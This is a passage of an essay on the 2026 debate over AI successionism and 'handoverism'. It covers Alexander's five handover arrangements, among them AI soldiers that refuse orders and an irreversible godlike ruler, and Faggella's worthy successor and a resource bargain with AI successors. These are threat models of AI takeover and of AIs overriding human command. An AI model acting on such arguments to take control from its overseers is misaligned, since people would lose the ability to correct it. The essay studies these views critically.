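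Hendrycks wants AIs to enter society through particular roles and long relationships. He would restrict their autonomy until they have done so, but he does not want humans to rule over them for ever. An AI that had shared years of private history with someone would then protect that person partly out of self-interest. Samuel's pluralist might welcome this as a way to make room for new minds. But it bases an AI's standing on its roles and relationships rather than its capacity to suffer, so an AI with no human friends would count for very little to the community, however much pain it was in.

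It would also change how people treat one another. If a house is on fire with a stranger on one floor and your AI companion of twenty years on another, Hendrycks's formula could imply that you should save the AI. Williams would have chosen the stranger without asking what you and the stranger had in common.

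## Who counts as a successionist: the dispute of 2026

On 9 September, Hendrycks (2026) warned in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. The magazine that published the article tagged it "successionism", along with effective altruism, longtermism and accelerationism. Over the next ten weeks, several writers argued about who should count as a successionist.

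Accepting a risk is different from wanting the outcome. A climber who accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling doesn't hope to fall, and a utilitarian who risks everyone's lives may be reckless without wanting humanity gone. The description also fits Faggella badly, since machines that were merely blissful would not meet his standard.

### Torres on the label

The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who is alarmed about AI in general, wrote an essay on AI successionism and those who welcome humanity's end. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) calls on people to pull the emergency brakes "pretty much immediately", and the researchers he quotes there mostly fear a machine that nobody has managed to align. People who welcome humanity's end create a different danger, because a machine that did exactly what these people wanted could still leave no humans. In July he had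 suggested in his newsletter, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, that the deepest disagreement about AI might be between two views of what makes it dangerous, rather than between optimists and critics.

On 6 October, in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) cited Häggström's essay and Samuel's Vox article as recent uses of the term and objected that it hides a much wider wish for posthumans to replace humans. Torres attributes this wish to the "TESCREAL" movement, whose name is an acronym for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. Torres says most of its members want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. They may strongly object to separate AIs that displace people like an invasive species on an island, so a reader who hears only about successionists might mistake them for defenders of humanity.

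One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, who doesn't appear to be a successionist but has argued that people can survive superintelligence only by merging with it. Altman also signed up with a company that plans to preserve brains so that someone can later digitise them. Torres also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, though he says they carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that humanity should die out.

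The case against such people therefore depends on an inference. Torres distinguishes creating or becoming a posthuman species from the later step of replacing humanity with it. Someone who wants only the first holds the "coexistence view". Torres considers this view totally implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans could put to other purposes.

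That prediction may be sound. Orangutans are of little practical use to people, and the forests they mainly live in keep shrinking because of people. But they survive, partly because some people care about them, so uselessness doesn't guarantee extinction. Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't justify calling everyone who hopes for coexistence "pro-extinctionist". Someone can support a road through a forest because she wrongly believes the deer will adapt, without wanting the deer to die.

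Torres is more convincing about what the label leaves out. The biologist on the balcony in New York expected only a select group to merge with AI, and "successionist" poorly describes the danger he poses to everyone else.

A post by Elon Musk shows how hard it can be to apply any of these labels. On 5 October he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system and then has no further role. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans, and that Marcus found it terrifying. But Musk didn't say what would happen to humans after they had built superintelligence. He could have meant that they would go extinct or that they would live on comfortably.

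### Scott Alexander's defence of handover

Scott Alexander, who in 2024 had felt some resistance to being replaced even by admirable AIs, thought critics were using the word too broadly. He answered them in "Against Against Handover". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the first part of an investor's newsletter series, dates the piece to October. Alexander defines true successionism as the view that AIs should take over even if they kill humans or override their interests. He considers this very bad, and roughly what AI safety exists to prevent. He uses "handoverism" for the view that humans should put their own interests first but might serve them well by giving aligned AIs positions of control.

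He finds handoverism plausible because he sees government as a service. On the liberal view he favours, a state exists to provide things like order and coordination so that people can pursue their own goals. If a machine collected the rubbish better than people did, hardly anyone would insist on human dustmen, and he sees no reason to treat presidents differently.

Alexander describes five arrangements, from weakest to strongest. The first, which he calls "Kemalist AI", addresses a problem that would exist even if nobody wanted machines to rule. Soldiers and workers who believe in democracy can stop a president from becoming a dictator, but they lose that power once machines do their jobs. If the machines obey the president, he can stage a coup whenever he likes. If they need joint orders from the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs, those few people can agree to share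 the country among themselves. Alexander's solution is to align the AI soldiers with democracy itself, so that they would refuse an order to overthrow it, as many human soldiers would.

This argument is strong because it makes refusing any handover look dangerous too. But the name presumably refers to the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. An AI army devoted to democracy would likewise have to judge when democracy was under threat. If two candidates claimed to have won an election, it might have to pick one, and no human force could overrule it.

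The stronger proposals hand over more control. In "President Claude", a perfectly aligned AI runs for president against human politicians, and voters could presumably dismiss it at the next election. In "Parliament of Angels", each citizen trains an AI delegate to vote as the citizen would with more knowledge and time, and can override it on any issue. In the fifth proposal, "God", people who are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. They would then have no further say unless it chose to give them one. Handoverism therefore includes one arrangement that people couldn't reverse. The case for a robot dustman supports only the reversible ones, since a city can always cancel the contract.

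### Ruxandra Teslo on self-determination

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, published *Handing over humanity* (2026) three weeks after moving to San Francisco. The essay is about the people she was meeting there, and it begins with a man building AI at one of the big laboratories. He told her that a benevolent AI would probably rule humanity for ever. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everybody dying.

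Like Alexander, Teslo distinguishes handover from wanting humans to disappear, a wish she doesn't think is common. Her main example of that wish is "The Silicon Man", an essay by Ginevra Davis, who spoke at Faggella's San Francisco symposium. Davis writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and, like Musk, compares humans to a bootloader. Teslo says the essay treats humanity's displacement and extinction almost as a vocation.

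Most of Teslo's objections concern the futures that are supposed to be good. Under a handover, she argues, people would be kept in comfort but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or at what point most of humanity would have consented. She also sees no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work. She doubts that anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent, which "God" assumes.

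Teslo and Alexander disagree about what self-government is for. If it is only a way to get good laws, a machine that makes better laws is an improvement. But many people who lived under competent colonial administrations wanted independence even when they expected the roads to get worse. A grown man whose parents chose his job, house and wife would also have lost something, even if they had chosen well. People let judges and central banks decide some things, but they keep some power to change the rules those bodies follow. Teslo's objection is therefore strongest against "God" and weakest against the delegates, whom any citizen could overrule.

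Consent raises a further problem. If 80 per cent of people voted for a permanent handover, the other 20 per cent would lose their say against their will, and so would everyone born later. A vote to try an AI president for four years wouldn't do the minority such lasting harm. Alexander could answer that people who keep control in name may end up under a handful of humans with robot armies, and that most of humanity wouldn't have consented to that either. Someone who shared Teslo's worry might reply that it would be better not to build the armies.

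The right to take back control might also be of little use by the time anyone wanted it. In November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that people already hand over more and more of civilisation's work, and that their abilities will decline as they think less. He called this "cognitive enfeeblement". On his account, citizens could keep the legal power to override their AI delegates but lose the ability to tell when they should.

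Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of handoverism, as does a higher share of people in core roles inside them, according to Parekh. The estimate is one newcomer's impression, and it counts both people who welcome a handover and people who are only resigned to it.

By then people were already using "handoverist" less precisely. On 16 November the investor Bill Gurley urged everyone who thinks about AI to learn the term, in a post that Parekh reproduces. Gurley wrote that many in the AI community believe humanity "should—or inevitably will" give AI control of the world. That opening leaves out Alexander's condition that human interests come first, and without that condition "handoverist" would also describe Sutton. Three days later, in the weekly AI newsletter *AI #195*, Zvi listed the policy writer Dean Ball among those against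 handing the future to AIs.

### Where Faggella fits

Faggella counts as a successionist in the basic sense, but his views fit Alexander's two categories much less neatly on the questions of whose interests come first, who decides, and whether humans survive.

| View | Whose interests come first? | Who decides afterwards? | Do humans survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successionism, in Alexander's sense | The AIs' | The AIs | Perhaps not |
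| Merger with machines | Those of the people who merge | Enhanced people, with AIs | Some do in another form; the fate of the rest is disputed |
| Handoverism | Humans' | Aligned AIs, to varying degrees | Yes |
| Human self-rule | Humans' | Humans | Yes |
| Faggella's worthy successor | Nobody's in particular; the range of value matters most | The successor, once people have gladly agreed | Probably not for long in their present form |

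Faggella's answer to the question of who decides is surprisingly close to the one in "God". In both, people satisfy themselves that a mind is good enough, then let it choose the direction. But Alexander recommends this because he thinks it might be best for people, whereas Faggella thinks it would be best for value in general.

Two imagined machines illustrate the difference between a handoverist's position and Faggella's. The first feels nothing but governs flawlessly, and under its rule everyone is healthy, safe and free to live as they like. A handoverist could let it govern for ever, but Faggella would have to reject it as an heir because it isn't conscious. The second is conscious and endlessly inventive and would fill the galaxy with new things of value, but humans would live somewhat worse under it than if they had stayed in charge. A handoverist would have to refuse it, while Faggella's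 standard gives him reason to accept it.

He doesn't fit Alexander's definition of a successionist either. He wants a slow and friendly transition, and people would hardly be glad of a machine that killed people to take power. If people knowingly gave up their future for something they had come to value more, the successor would neither serve their interests nor override them. Similarly, a man who gives his house to a charity hasn't been robbed, but it would be odd to say the gift made him better off.

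People can give away only what belongs to them. Some would certainly refuse to give up the human future, and Faggella's definition doesn't settle what should happen to them. He is a successionist in Alexander's sense if he would go ahead with the handover anyway, but not if he would let their refusal stop it or would leave them a world of their own.

### A possible bargain

Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, suggested that there might be room for trade and compromise between the two sides. He and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote two chapters of *Better Futures*, a series on how to improve the future if humanity survives. In a question-and-answer session about the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse contrasted a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must remain recognisably human in its values, with the view that great futures must differ radically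 from the present. He cited Faggella's worthy successor as one version of the second view. Both sides want to prevent obvious catastrophes from AGI, but he expected them to disagree profoundly about what should come next.

Both sides could gain from a compromise adapted from Shulman and Bostrom's division of resources, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each side has an even chance of getting its way everywhere, so each can expect half of what it wants. They could instead agree that humans keep the solar system and a few nearby stars, say 1 per cent of everything within reach, while successors may settle the rest. If people who want humanity to last would find this 90 per cent as good as having everything, they do much better than the half they could otherwise expect. Supporters of successors, who care about how far value can spread, get 99 per cent.

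The agreement works only if the first group mainly wants humans to survive. Moorhouse described people who might find a future run by AI successors empty even if nothing in it was morally offensive. Someone who feels that way wants human values to guide the whole future, and would see the agreement as giving up 99 per cent of that future.

Faggella's side also needs a reason to sign. He believes that nobody can permanently stop intelligence from going beyond humanity, and anyone more than 99 per cent sure of winning everything would do better to wait than to sign. But he also fears that a race will produce a bad successor, so he needs time most of all, and people who oppose a successor could help him get it. They might support research into what would make a good successor, and stop seeking a permanent worldwide ban on creating one, if its supporters backed a long delay and a permanent home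 for humans.

There may be little time to negotiate. Häggström quotes a calculation by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who was responding to a November report on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. If AI has already almost doubled the speed of AI progress, the next doubling takes six months, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, then all the future doublings would take a year in total. Cotra calls this naive and expects progress to hit limits, though she thinks they are far off. Even people who want a pause disagree about when to have it. In the same forum session, one participant preferred an international pause in two years to one now, because AI could help with the research by then. Another replied that an early pause would build the institutions for a later one.

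The bargain would also need parties with the authority to make it. Faggella can't make promises for a mind that doesn't exist, and no one can make them for all of humanity. Governments might agree on what their companies may build, but they would then have to make sure that a successor that inherited power was also bound by the agreement.

Enforcing it would be the hardest part. Moorhouse didn't expect binding international treaties about space to hold even among humans, and a successor that controlled most of the galaxy could take back the last 1 per cent at any time. An aligned AI of the kind Alexander imagines might be strong enough to guard the border if people built it first and it grew as fast as the successor, but those who wanted humans to stay in charge would then have to start by handing their defence over to an AI.
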